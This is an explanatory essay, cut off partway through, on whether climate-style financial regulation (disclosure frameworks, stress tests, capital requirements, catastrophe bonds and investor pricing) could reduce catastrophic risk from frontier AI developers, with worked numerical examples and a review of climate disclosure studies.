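# Could financial stability regulation help govern catastrophic AI risk?

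## What is proposed, and the climate model behind it

Financial stability regulation is the rules and supervision meant to stop failures in finance from spreading and damaging the economy. Since 2015, central banks and other financial authorities have extended it to climate change, asking banks, insurers and listed companies to estimate what a warming climate could cost them and, increasingly, to publish their estimates. Several researchers and policy groups now want to treat advanced AI in much the same way. They hope that lenders and investors who can see how dangerous a company's AI work is will charge that company more for funding, and that the company will take more care as a result. Part of the appeal is that the institutions already exist and have legal powers. But governments created them to protect banks, policyholders and investors, and it is not obvious that the same powers would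 protect everyone else.

### The institutions and their powers

A supervisor is an authority, often part of a central bank, that examines banks or insurers and can order changes. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, described the work in *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon* (2015), a speech to insurers. Supervisors assess a firm's business plans, governance, risk management and models, and intervene early if they have concerns. They aim to make sure that a firm can fail safely, not to prevent every failure.

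Their strongest tool is the capital requirement, the minimum share of a bank's risk-weighted assets that its owners, rather than its lenders, must fund. Suppose the requirement is 10%. A $100 million loan with a risk weight of 100% then requires $10 million of the owners' money. If the authorities raise the weight to 150%, the same loan requires $15 million. Owners expect a higher return than depositors do, so the bank will usually want to charge that borrower a higher interest rate. Supervisors also run stress tests, in which banks estimate their losses under a scenario the supervisor sets. According to *What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation*, the major central banks adopted these tests after the 2008 crisis revealed risks that banks' own models had missed. Testing many banks at once lets supervisors look for trouble that would spread between them.

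Credit rating agencies, such as Moody's and S&P, are private companies that publish opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay. They can't order anyone to do anything, but they have influence because lenders rely on their ratings. Many funds are allowed to hold only bonds rated "investment grade", so a company that loses that rating loses buyers for its bonds and pays more to borrow.

Securities regulators can require companies to disclose information. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025) describe how this works in the United States, where the regulator is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A listed company files an annual report, quarterly reports, and a bulletin within four business days of certain significant events. Much of what goes into these filings depends on financial materiality, a test which requires a company to disclose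 information that would matter to a reasonable investor's decision. For uncertain events, American courts weigh probability against magnitude, so an unlikely event can still be material if the loss to the company would be large enough. The European Union has favoured a wider test, double materiality, which also counts a company's effects on society and the environment. Under either test, regulators can punish a company for hiding a danger, but disclosure law does not let them make the company remove it.

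### How climate change became a matter for central banks

In April 2015 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies asked the Financial Stability Board to review how the financial sector could take account of climate change. The Board, which Carney then chaired, coordinates financial authorities across countries. He gave his speech that September at Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

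Carney mainly argued that the worst damage from climate change lies beyond the planning horizon of the people who could prevent it. Central bankers who set interest rates look about two years ahead, and those who guard financial stability look ahead perhaps a decade. Credit ratings typically cover only the next three years. The present generation has no direct reason to prevent damage that will fall on a later one, and by the time that damage threatens the banks, it may be too late to avoid. He called this the "tragedy of the horizon", after the economists' "tragedy of the commons".

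Carney then distinguished three ways climate change can cause financial loss. Physical risk is loss from damage. Lloyd's had estimated that a rise in sea level of about 20 centimetres at the tip of Manhattan since the 1950s increased insured losses in New York from Superstorm Sandy by 30%. Liability risk is loss from legal claims by people who have been harmed. Carney cited asbestos as a warning, since analysts expected it to cost insurers $85 billion in the United States, though he thought it premature to take the comparison too far. Transition risk is loss from changes in policy, technology and markets. If governments were to hold warming to two degrees, companies could burn only between a fifth and a third of the world's proven reserves of oil, gas and coal, and the rest would lose most of its value. If investors realised this suddenly, their reaction could start a financial crisis, so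 Carney wanted them to adjust early.

His main remedy was information. Nearly 400 climate disclosure schemes already existed, and he thought their variety made them hard to use, so he proposed a single voluntary standard designed by industry. He also suggested that governments give guidance on future carbon prices and that stress tests explore how climate change would affect different businesses. He rejected the more forceful option of changing capital requirements to favour green lending, arguing that using financial stability rules for other ends had a bad history.

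Carney wanted to protect finance from climate change, but left elected governments to decide how far to cut emissions. He thought better information could speed up the shift to a low-carbon economy, but only if investors believed governments would carry out their policies. An investor marks down a coal mine mainly because a carbon tax or a ban may be coming. Anyone who hopes to restrain AI developers through finance needs an equivalent, perhaps an expected licensing law or a large award of damages. They are also asking financial authorities for something closer to the use that Carney ruled out.

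In December 2015 the Financial Stability Board created the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), under the businessman Michael Bloomberg. Its first 29 members came from banks, insurers, fund managers, large companies, accounting firms and rating agencies. The TCFD started from a simple account of markets: investors cannot price a risk correctly if companies do not tell them about it, and money then goes to the wrong places. Its recommendations of June 2017 asked companies to report under four headings:

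- **Governance:** how the board and managers oversee climate risks.
- **Strategy:** how those risks affect the business and its financial plans.
- **Risk management:** how the company identifies, assesses and manages them.
- **Metrics and targets:** what it measures, and what it is aiming for.

The headings cover eleven more specific disclosures. The framework spread quickly. TCFD's *2021 Status Report* (2021) counted 2,616 supporting organisations, up from 513 in 2018, and listed eight jurisdictions that had announced compulsory reporting based on the framework, including the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan. But the framework was easier to support than to apply, and the same report noted that companies were still struggling to quantify how climate change would affect them.

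Stress tests needed a shared picture of possible futures, which disclosure could not supply. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, publishes scenarios that provide one. In an "orderly" scenario, governments tighten climate policy early and gradually. In a "disorderly" one, they act late and abruptly, and in a "hot house world" they do little and physical damage mounts. Each scenario includes paths for variables such as carbon prices, temperature and national income. A bank can then ask how a given carbon price would affect a steelmaker's profits, and how much more likely the steelmaker would be to default on its loan.

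Meanwhile the voluntary standard was becoming firmer. In November 2021 the IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards are used in over 140 countries, announced an International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The new board based its drafts on the TCFD's work, and the climate draft covered elements of all eleven TCFD disclosures. The TCFD disbanded in October 2023, and the Financial Stability Board asked the IFRS Foundation to take over monitoring what companies disclose. Some American authorities have since withdrawn from parts of the climate structure, but others have copied its form. ESG Today's *TISFD Launches Proposed Framework for Reporting on Human Rights, Social Impact* describes a sister task force for inequality, which followed another for nature.

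### Three AI risks that are easy to confuse

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an advanced AI system causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or human extinction. The conduct of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, matters most here. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) gives the example of an AI system carrying out a cyberattack that severely damages a power grid. If the electricity stayed off across a large country for months, water pumps, refrigeration and hospitals would fail, and a great many people could die.

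Some experts think such outcomes are fairly likely. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey in which 272 specialists rated 24 kinds of AI risk for 2025 to 2030. They gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if business went on as usual. The survey's definition of catastrophe was looser than the one above, since a loss of more than $100 billion could qualify without any deaths. The survey period falls well within the decade or so that Carney said financial stability authorities look ahead. Distance in time, which is central to his argument about climate, is therefore a weaker explanation for the neglect of AI risk.

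When financial authorities speak of "AI risk", they often mean risks from the use of AI in finance rather than catastrophic AI risk. One concern is banks' own use of AI. SUERF's *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* lists customer support, fraud detection and money-laundering checks among the most common uses. AI systems that trade are a greater concern. The IMF's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) warns of crashes in which many AI systems react in parallel to the same information.

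Another concern is a crash in AI investments. Strauss and colleagues report that AI companies accounted for 80% of American stock market gains in 2025 up to October, and that OpenAI, then a private company, could sharply raise the share prices of its listed partners by announcing a deal. If the expected profits don't arrive, shareholders and lenders will lose heavily, even if no AI system harms anybody. A crash becomes more likely if AI is less capable than investors hoped, whereas many of the catastrophes that worry researchers require it to be very capable.

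Catastrophic harm from AI affects people whether or not they own shares or have a bank account. It overlaps with the financial concerns mainly in cyberattacks, because banks are among the targets. The Next Web (2026) reports that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said 109 banks had undergone stress tests for AI-powered attacks. A supervisor can use such a test to learn whether a bank could withstand an attack, but the test puts no pressure on the developer whose model made the attack possible.

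### The proposal as a chain

The proposal concerns that developer, and one can set it out as a chain of five links:

1. Developers disclose the dangers in their work.
2. Lenders, investors and insurers take those dangers into account when they set their prices.
3. Capital becomes dearer for riskier developers than for safer ones.
4. Developers make their work safer in order to get cheaper capital.
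5. The danger of catastrophe falls.

The scheme fails if any one of its steps fails. Companies may disclose only platitudes. Financiers may read a frank disclosure and conclude, correctly, that most of the harm would fall on other people. A developer may respond to more expensive capital by improving only its paperwork, or by finding funders who do not ask about risk. Even if one company becomes more careful, the world may be no safer if a reckless rival takes its customers.

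The size of the price difference also matters. A company's cost of capital is the return it must offer lenders and shareholders for their money, and analysts measure differences in it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If a developer has borrowed $10 billion at a rate 50 basis points higher than a safer competitor's, it pays an extra $50 million a year. On financial grounds alone, the developer would adopt a precaution to avoid that charge only if the precaution cost less than $50 million a year. That amount may cover a good deal of testing, but perhaps not a long delay in releasing a profitable model.

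Several proposals borrow the design of financial regulation but do not work through the financial system. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, bases an early-warning system for frontier AI on Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk lessons from trading post* proposes making AI companies hold capital in proportion to how far their models depart from what their makers intend. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* considers giving these companies dedicated supervisors. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration was weighing a regulator modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, which the SEC oversees. All of these schemes would regulate AI developers directly, so they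 could succeed even if investors ignored catastrophic risk, and evidence about climate finance has little bearing on them.

### Who has argued for it

Mardi Witzel and Niraj Bhargava made an early and detailed case for the disclosure link in *AI-Related Risk* (2023), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They approach AI through ESG, the practice of judging companies on environmental, social and governance matters as well as on their accounts. The industry standards that the ISSB inherited covered data privacy and security at software companies, but not the accuracy, fairness or explainability of AI models. Witzel and Bhargava urged the ISSB to fill this gap while the global standards were still in draft.

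Under their scheme, a company would first state its role, such as developing, buying or hosting AI for others. Under the TCFD's four headings, it would then report which body oversees AI risk; which AI risks could affect its cash flows, access to finance and cost of capital; how it ranks and monitors those risks; and what it measures and whether a third party has checked the measurements. Developers and heavy users would report more than light users, and the authors suggest that developers may need their own industry standard.

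The paper is a weaker precedent for governing catastrophe than its form suggests. Witzel and Bhargava consider only financial materiality; they mention the harms a company imposes on the rest of the economy but leave them for later. They also consider only "narrow" AI, and saw nothing in the systems of 2023 that should allow them to escape human control. That assessment is now dated, since by mid-2026 Saeri and colleagues were describing systems that perform at expert level across many professions. Witzel and Bhargava both work with NuEnergy.ai, an AI governance company, so they have an interest in firms doing more AI governance.

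The proposal's best evidence that investors care is that Google lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after its Bard chatbot made a factual error. The fall shows how fast investors react to news about an AI product. But they were presumably alarmed because the product looked worse than its competitors, and they might welcome a model that is dangerous because it is so capable.

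Later authors have said more about pricing. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, express an investor's view of an AI project as

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X),

where E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) measures how widely the return might vary, and λ is the investor's dislike of that variation. Take two projects with an expected return of $100 million, and let λ be 0.5. If σ is $20 million for one and $60 million for the other, they are worth $90 million and $70 million to the investor, who will therefore offer the more uncertain developer worse terms. As the authors acknowledge, E(X) is a private return, and harm to outsiders does not enter it unless somebody puts it there.

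Tomei and colleagues also let λ depend on how much less investors know than the company does, and the effect can go either way. Disclosure will raise the company's cost of capital if ignorance had made investors too bold, and lower it if ignorance had made them too nervous. The company that gets cheaper capital may be a developer whose work remains dangerous to everyone else. This does not trouble Tomei and colleagues, who want to speed the adoption of AI as well as make it safer, and who do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

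Strauss and colleagues argue directly that disclosure lowers the cost of capital for companies that govern AI well. The newest drafts mostly expand what companies would report. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), for example, keeps the four headings but adds a company's impacts on society, following the idea of double materiality.

Unlike the other proposals, the one in the AI Frontiers article targets catastrophe directly. It would have developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put up money and collect a high yearly payment from the developer, but lose some or all of their money if a specified AI disaster occurred. An independent index of safety practices would work like a credit rating, with riskier developers paying a surcharge. According to the article, this should reduce even the likelihood of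 human extinction. No bond could usefully pay out after extinction, so any such reduction depends entirely on the surcharge being large enough to change what developers do beforehand.

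## Theory: when can a financial price reflect a catastrophe?

Investors set a price by estimating what they themselves could lose. Someone who could lose $100 in a catastrophe will want compensation for the chance of losing $100, however much everyone else would lose. This is a problem for the second link in the chain, because lenders, investors and insurers may fully understand a danger to the public and still charge the developer very little for it.

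### What a developer's owners can lose

Company law gives shareholders limited liability, so they can lose the money they put into a company, but its creditors cannot take their personal assets. A lender can likewise lose only the loan.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer is worth $1 trillion and its models have a 0.5% chance each year of causing a catastrophe with $10 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is $50 billion a year. The owners can lose at most their $1 trillion company, so their expected loss is $5 billion a year. This assumes courts always hold the developer liable, but victims may be unable to prove which model caused the harm or that anyone was careless. If courts hold the developer liable one time in five, the owners' expected loss falls to $1 billion a year, which is 0.1% of the company's value and 2% of the expected cost to society.

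A precaution that halved the danger would then be worth $25 billion a year to society but only $500 million to the owners, who would reject it if it cost $1 billion. A lender who expected to lose the whole loan if the courts ruined the developer would also want about 10 basis points of extra interest, or $10 million a year on a $10 billion loan.

More generally, let p be the yearly probability of catastrophe, q the chance that the developer has to pay, H the harm and V the value of the company. Then

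owners' expected loss = p × q × (the smaller of H and V),

while the expected cost to society is p × H. The table changes one input at a time.

| Case | Expected social cost per year | Owners' expected loss | Share of company value | Share of social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $50 billion | $1 billion | 10 basis points | 2% |
| Probability of 1% | $100 billion | $2 billion | 20 basis points | 2% |
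| Harm of $1 trillion | $5 billion | $1 billion | 10 basis points | 20% |
| Harm of $100 trillion | $500 billion | $1 billion | 10 basis points | 0.2% |
| Developer worth $100 billion | $50 billion | $0.1 billion | 10 basis points | 0.2% |
| Developer always pays | $50 billion | $5 billion | 50 basis points | 10% |

Once the harm exceeds the value of the company, a catastrophe ten or a hundred times worse does not increase the charge. The probability p cancels out of the last column, so disclosure can give investors a better estimate of p, and therefore a more accurate charge, but it cannot make them bear a larger share of the harm. Only a change in q, or in who has to pay, would increase that share.

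The calculation is a little too pessimistic because it assumes that a developer that escapes liability loses nothing, when its customers might leave and its government might shut it down. To account for this, we can define q more broadly as the chance that the catastrophe ruins the owners for any reason. But even if q were 100%, the owners would bear only a tenth of the cost in the starting example.

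Legal scholars call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court might order. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), an article about AI legal advice, gives the economist Steven Shavell's standard argument that such a company will disregard any liability beyond its assets. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, tests whether frontier developers are judgment-proof by asking if they could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many start-ups plausibly could not, though Trout's valuations date from mid-2025 and the leading start-ups have grown a great deal since.

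Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem, and that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence probably matter at least as much. This seems right for a $20 billion accident, but the harm in the starting example is 500 times larger, and no company could pay for it.

Trout also objects that the textbook model counts only a company's present assets, not the future profits it would lose in bankruptcy. That objection doesn't apply to the figures above, because a company's market value already includes the profits investors expect. A harder objection to answer is Trout's suspicion that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against a major accident. If Trout is right, a surcharge of 10 basis points has little chance of changing their behavior.

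### When nobody is left to trade

Extinction raises a different problem, which would remain even if shareholders had unlimited liability. Economists write the price of an asset as

price = E[M × Y],

where Y is what the asset will pay at some future date, E means the average over possible futures, and M, the stochastic discount factor, measures how much investors value a dollar in each of those futures. M is high in futures where they are poor and low where they are rich. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that if humanity is extinct, M is zero, since no one is left to value the payment.

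Let π be the chance of extinction before the payment date. Each asset's price then equals (1 − π) times its average value over the futures in which people survive. Dividing the price of one asset by the price of another that pays out on the same date cancels (1 − π), so the ratio does not depend on the chance of extinction.

Suppose a careful developer and a reckless one have each issued a bond that sells for $80. Investors then learn that the reckless developer has a 10% chance of causing extinction before the bonds fall due. If nothing else changes, both bonds fall to $72, and so does a government bond that was selling for $80. People who chose the careful developer's bond are no better off, because extinction would make their bond worthless too. Investors therefore have no reason to accept a lower return from the careful developer, so the third link, in which riskier developers pay more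 for capital than safer ones, fails even though nobody has made a mistake.

The economist Alex Tabarrok makes the argument without mathematics in *Can You Short the Apocalypse?* (2017). An investor who expects IBM's dividends to fall can sell IBM and buy something else, but one who expects a nuclear war has no useful investment to switch to. Spending everything now would bring less pleasure with each extra dollar, and would leave the investor broke if the war didn't come. American share prices barely moved during the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but Tabarrok does not take that as reassurance that war was unlikely.

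Econlib (2017) argues that a 0.1% chance of nuclear war would probably move share prices by less than 0.1%, which is less than they often move in an ordinary day. When markets fall during a nuclear crisis, investors may fear something milder, such as a breakdown in trade between countries that remain at peace.

Some professionals have given this as investment advice. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Peter Berezin of BCA Research put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war in the next year at 10% and told clients to keep buying shares. According to *Why investors should stop worrying (and learn to love the bomb)*, the firm reasoned that once a missile is on its way, "the size and composition of your portfolio becomes irrelevant". Buiter (2022) replied that investors should not ignore a risk merely because they cannot hedge it, and suspected an "apocalypse-denial bubble". Buiter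 could be right that shares were too expensive, but if every asset was overpriced for the same reason, correcting the error would not have raised the cost of capital specifically for the companies that added to the danger.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) pose a more serious challenge in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, arguing that markets should respond to expected extinction. People who doubt they will be alive in twenty years have less reason to save. When people save less, borrowers must offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation) to attract funds. By this reasoning, a 0.5% yearly chance of extinction should add about half a percentage point to the rate. That is five times the surcharge in the starting example, but hospitals and AI developers alike would pay it. A developer that reduced the danger would lower its rivals' borrowing costs by as much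 as its own.

A rise in interest rates also doesn't show whether investors expect catastrophe or very rapid growth. Chow and colleagues find that the prospect of very rapid growth should raise rates too, because people who expect to be much richer also save less. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, calls the two extremes "doom" and "bliss". If AI made goods so plentiful that wealth stopped mattering, M would be zero, as it would after extinction, and no asset price in their model can distinguish the two.

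Interest rates have moved the other way. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Average yields at some maturities fell by more than 10 basis points and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. In a simple model, the average fall would mean that investors had cut their estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 percentage points, or had come to expect slower growth in consumption. There are other possible explanations, such as AI enriching households that save a lot, and Andrews and Farboodi do not claim to have settled the matter. Investors evidently think that AI matters for the whole economy, but it would be hard to find a warning about extinction in these prices, and even harder to tell which developer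 it concerned.

The social cost of extinction risk can be much higher than market prices suggest, even if nobody has misjudged the odds. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an imaginary planner who cares about everyone's welfare would often give up a substantial share of all consumption to remove the risk, even where the long-run risk looks almost negligible.

### Disasters that investors survive

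Investors may charge more than the simple calculation suggests for the risk of a catastrophe that people would survive. They would be poorer afterwards, so each dollar would matter more to them, which makes assets that fail at such a time less attractive. In one common model of risk aversion, a dollar is worth about five times as much after consumption has fallen by a third. The 10 basis points in the starting example would then become about 50. The surcharge can keep growing with the severity of the disaster until the disaster is one that kills everyone, at which point the difference between developers disappears.

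That reasoning assumes that the developer's shares do badly in the disaster. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, considers a disaster in which they do well. Suppose AI suddenly becomes so productive that the economy grows by half, but most of the gains go to the owners of private AI companies and the typical investor's consumption falls by a quarter. Shares in listed AI companies would pay off just when that investor needed money, so people would buy them beforehand as insurance. In Chen's model, when the yearly chance of such an event rises from 0.1% to 1%, the price of AI shares rises from about 10 to more than 26 times their dividends. Raising the chance that the event ends in extinction to one in five lowers this multiple to about 20, which is still far above the multiple for other shares.

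AI agents wrote most of Chen's paper to a human specification, and the size of the effects it reports depends on assumed values. Even so, the direction of those effects is awkward for the proposal. If investors fear that AI will take their livelihoods, a frank account of how likely that is could make it cheaper for the companies responsible to raise capital.

Prices reflect accidents much better when the company can afford to pay for them. Tomei and colleagues use the example of BP's 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and settlements, and its market value fell by $105 billion, or 55%. Its shareholders lost money because BP was rich enough to pay and the law made it do so.

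Now suppose that the $1 trillion developer has a 2% chance each year of an accident costing $20 billion, and would have to pay in four out of five cases. The expected social cost is $400 million a year, of which the owners bear $320 million, or 80%. The price reflects most of the harm, but the owners' expected loss is only about 3 basis points of the company's value. A developer might buy better security to avoid that loss but would be unlikely to delay a profitable model.

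Pricing small accidents could still reduce the chance of large ones. Trout argues that efforts to prevent catastrophes that insurers can cover should also help prevent those they cannot, to the extent the two are correlated. Stronger protection against the theft of a model might well help prevent both. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving bad medical advice probably does nothing about an AI system that its developer can no longer control. A developer that wants to cut its accident costs will choose whichever measure cuts them most cheaply, even if that measure does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

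### What better information can correct

The strongest case for disclosure is that investors currently misjudge the risks they do bear. In their formula for a project's value, E(X) − λσ(X), Tomei and colleagues make λ, the investor's dislike of uncertainty, depend on I, the gap between what the company knows and what the investor knows:

λ(I) = λ₀ × e^(sI).

Here λ₀ is the investor's attitude when fully informed, and s determines whether ignorance makes the investor more nervous or bolder. In the earlier example, E(X) was $100 million and σ was $60 million, so a fully informed investor with a λ₀ of 0.5 values the project at $70 million. If I is 1 and s is 0.5, the uninformed investor is too nervous and values it at about $51 million. If s is −0.5 instead, the uninformed investor is too bold and values it at about $82 million. In both cases, disclosure corrects the error and brings the valuation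 back to $70 million.

But it does not make E(X) include harm to outsiders, and the penalty for uncertainty is too small to make up for the omission. In the starting example, the owners have a 0.1% chance each year of losing $1 trillion. Suppose the company's value already varies by $300 billion a year for ordinary business reasons. Adding the independent risk of catastrophe raises σ only to about $302 billion, because standard deviation gives little weight to rare events. With λ at 0.5, the penalty grows by about $0.8 billion. This increase and the expected loss of $1 billion would together lower the investor's valuation of the company by $1.8 billion, compared with a social cost of $50 billion.

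Tomei and colleagues describe four market mechanisms that would use the disclosed information, and give an example of each:

- **Insurance:** owners of commercial buildings put on new roofs and made other improvements when insurers raised premiums.
- **Auditing:** Zoom brought in outside security firms after critics found weaknesses in its video calls, and then strengthened its encryption.
- **Procurement:** NASA's strict standards for Apollo contractors led to safer and more reliable aerospace technology.
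- **Due diligence:** BP's investors demanded fuller disclosure after the spill, and BP committed $5 billion a year to cleaner energy.

These are case histories with no comparison group, so they can't show how much the market mechanism contributed. In each case, the party applying the pressure was protecting its own money, data or astronauts. Procurement is the most promising of the four for catastrophic risk, because a government buyer can write protection for the public into a contract even if it wouldn't bear the loss itself. But the government would then be using its power as a customer, which doesn't require investors to price the risk.

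### Investors who own the whole market

Some investors, whom legal scholars call universal owners, hold shares in almost every listed company. If an AI developer caused a catastrophe, they would lose money on the other companies it harmed as well as on the developer. Dharmapala and Khanna write in *Controlling Externalities* that interest in universal owners grew because regulation and liability did not seem to make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

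Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, considers what would happen if the fund manager BlackRock forced Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, and each company's share price fell by 20% as a result. BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on those shares. Using a standard climate model, Condon estimates that the cuts would prevent $9.7 billion of damage to the rest of BlackRock's portfolio over a century, so BlackRock would gain overall.

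The same reasoning applies to the developer above. Suppose a precaution halves the danger but costs the developer $10 billion a year. The developer's own expected loss falls by only $500 million, so shareholders who own nothing else would reject it. A fund that owns 5% of every listed company would bear $500 million of the cost. If half of the social harm would fall on the profits of other listed companies, the fund would save about $650 million a year and should vote for the precaution. If only a third would, the fund would save about $440 million and should vote against it.

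The conclusion is sensitive to a number nobody knows. Condon's conclusion would also reverse if the avoided damage were 35% smaller, because BlackRock would then lose by intervening. But Condon uses a climate model with a long history, and nothing comparable exists for AI catastrophes. The AI case is stronger in one respect, because the losses may come sooner. At Condon's discount rate of 7% a year, a loss fifty years away keeps about 3% of its weight, while a loss five years away keeps about 71%.

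Universal owners also have a financial stake in only part of a catastrophe's harm. Deaths reduce the value of their portfolios only through lost profits, and extinction would leave no portfolios at all. These investors would also gain if AI made every company more productive, so they might favour speed over caution. Pressure on one developer achieves little if a rival takes its place, especially a rival whose shares the fund does not own. Legal duties are a further obstacle. Condon notes that directors must act in the interests of their own company, and that a fund manager owes duties to each fund's investors, some of whom may hold mainly the companies under pressure.

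If universal owners did act, they would mostly vote their shares and talk to managers. An index fund has to hold the shares in its index, so it cannot punish a developer by selling them. Voting and talking to managers could still be useful for restraining developers, but they work through the owners' control of the company rather than the cost of capital.

Large investors can recognise a catastrophic risk and still fund companies connected with it, as they have with nuclear weapons. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that investors held more than $513 billion in the shares and bonds of companies that make nuclear weapons in 2024, although financiers such as Warren Buffett had repeatedly warned of nuclear war. BlackRock's list of the ten most likely geopolitical risks included three involving nuclear weapons. The comparison with AI is loose, since an investor may believe that nuclear weapons prevent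 wars, and governments rather than manufacturers decide whether to use them.

### Costs that the law creates

Ordinary investors have a different reason to care about the harm a company does to others. They may expect the law to make the company pay for it eventually. *Universal Owners, Shareholder Primacy, and Stakeholderism* contrasts universal owners, who already bear the cost through their other holdings, with ESG investors, who bet that regulation, damaged reputations or changing norms will later impose it on the company that caused the harm.

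A bet on future regulation can affect the price far more than the catastrophe does. Suppose investors see a 10% chance each year of a law that would restrict the most dangerous models, and expect the law to reduce the developer's value by a fifth. Their expected loss is $20 billion a year, or 200 basis points. That is twenty times the surcharge for the catastrophe, because a regulator can impose costs before any disaster, and at a level the company can pay. If the law would spare a safer developer, that developer can raise money more cheaply now. This is Carney's transition risk, and it is the best theoretical argument for the pricing link.

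Finance then passes on the effect of a policy made elsewhere. If investors expect no such law, the 200 basis points disappear, so the mechanism is weakest where governments are doing least. It cannot replace the law, but it can bring the law's effect forward by a few years, which could be valuable in a fast-moving industry.

Liability is weaker than expected regulation because a company can pay only a limited amount. Its effect also depends on the legal rule. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that under negligence, a developer that met the standard of care owes nothing, however great the harm. This gives the owners a reason to meet the standard but no reason to reduce the remaining danger. Stricter rules and compulsory insurance could raise q, though not above 100%.

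Investors would also have to estimate p. If reasonable estimates of this yearly probability range from 0.01% to 5%, and q is one in five, the fair surcharge ranges from 0.2 to 100 basis points. A developer will borrow from the lender with the lowest estimate. The critics Trout cites say that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win market share. Lenders face the same temptation. Short horizons make underpricing worse, because a lender whose loan will be repaid in two years has little reason to consider a law or lawsuit that may take five.

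### Supervisors who look at the whole system

A supervisor, unlike a lender, can act on losses that would fall on others. A bank that lends to a reckless developer considers the risk to its own loan. A supervisor can also consider what would happen to every other bank if the developer's model shut down a country's payment systems or bankrupted thousands of borrowers, and can require the lending bank to hold more capital because of that risk.

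The charge could be substantial. In the earlier example, a higher risk weight required a bank to fund another $5 million of a $100 million loan with its owners' money. If that money costs 8 percentage points more a year than deposits, the extra cost is $400,000 a year, or 40 basis points on the loan. That is four times what a lender would charge in the starting example, and it doesn't depend on who would win a lawsuit.

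Supervisors can also cope better with deep uncertainty, up to a point. They can run a stress test without anyone agreeing on how likely its scenario is. But a capital requirement needs a specific number, and a bank could reasonably ask why the risk weight was 150% and not 110%. The time horizon is less of an obstacle for AI risk than for climate change.

Financial regulation is limited mainly by its reach and purpose. Higher capital requirements affect bank loans, so a developer can avoid them by selling shares, issuing bonds or spending a parent company's profits. Supervisors also have a duty to protect the financial system. They can count damage to banks from a cyberattack, but their usual calculations would leave out most of the deaths from an engineered pandemic. Extinction fits those calculations even less, because no amount of capital would keep a bank solvent if everyone died. A public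 authority, unlike an investor, can try to prevent extinction without expecting to be paid, but a supervisor who made loans more expensive for that reason would be protecting people rather than banks, and would probably need new powers from the legislature.

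## Natural experiments on mandatory climate disclosure

Climate disclosure rules let researchers test parts of the chain. When a government requires some companies to report on climate but not similar ones, researchers can compare the two groups and estimate what the rule changed.

Such a rule might lead companies to disclose more, investors to change what they own, or emissions to fall. Only lower emissions help the climate, and a similar rule for AI would succeed only if it made catastrophe less likely. Companies may not disclose more even when the law requires it. *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (2024) examines a French law that requires private companies with more than 500 employees to report their emissions. Of the 2,124 companies in the sample, only 1,137, or about 53%, filed even one report between 2014 and 2021.

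### The French law on investors

In August 2015, France passed a law requiring insurers, pension funds and asset managers, but not banks, to report on climate from January 2016. These institutional investors had to estimate the emissions of the companies they funded, analyse their exposure to physical and transition risk, and say whether their portfolios were consistent with two degrees of warming. They could choose their own methods and leave something out if they explained why.

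In *Showing off cleaner hands*, Mésonnier and Nguyen (2021), two economists at the French central bank, examined what happened to these investors' holdings of fossil-fuel shares and bonds. Their data came from the euro area's central banks, which record how much of each security each type of investor in each country holds. The data show, for example, how much of a particular oil company's bond French insurers held in a given quarter, but not which insurers held it. The main sample has 524,689 observations between the end of 2013 and September 2019, covering 5,629 securities from 2,057 fossil-fuel companies.

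A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because oil prices, share prices and public attitudes also changed after 2015. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in a group that the rule did not affect. Suppose French institutional investors cut their fossil-fuel holdings by 20% while French banks raised theirs by 5%. The gap of 25 percentage points leaves out anything that affected all of French finance equally. But institutional investors may have been behaving differently from banks in every country. If they raised their holdings by 10% elsewhere in the euro area, and banks there raised theirs by 5%, the law's estimated effect is a cut of 30 points. In general,

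effect = (ΔFI − ΔFB) − (ΔEI − ΔEB),

where Δ is the change after 2015, F stands for France, E for elsewhere in the euro area, I for institutional investors and B for banks.

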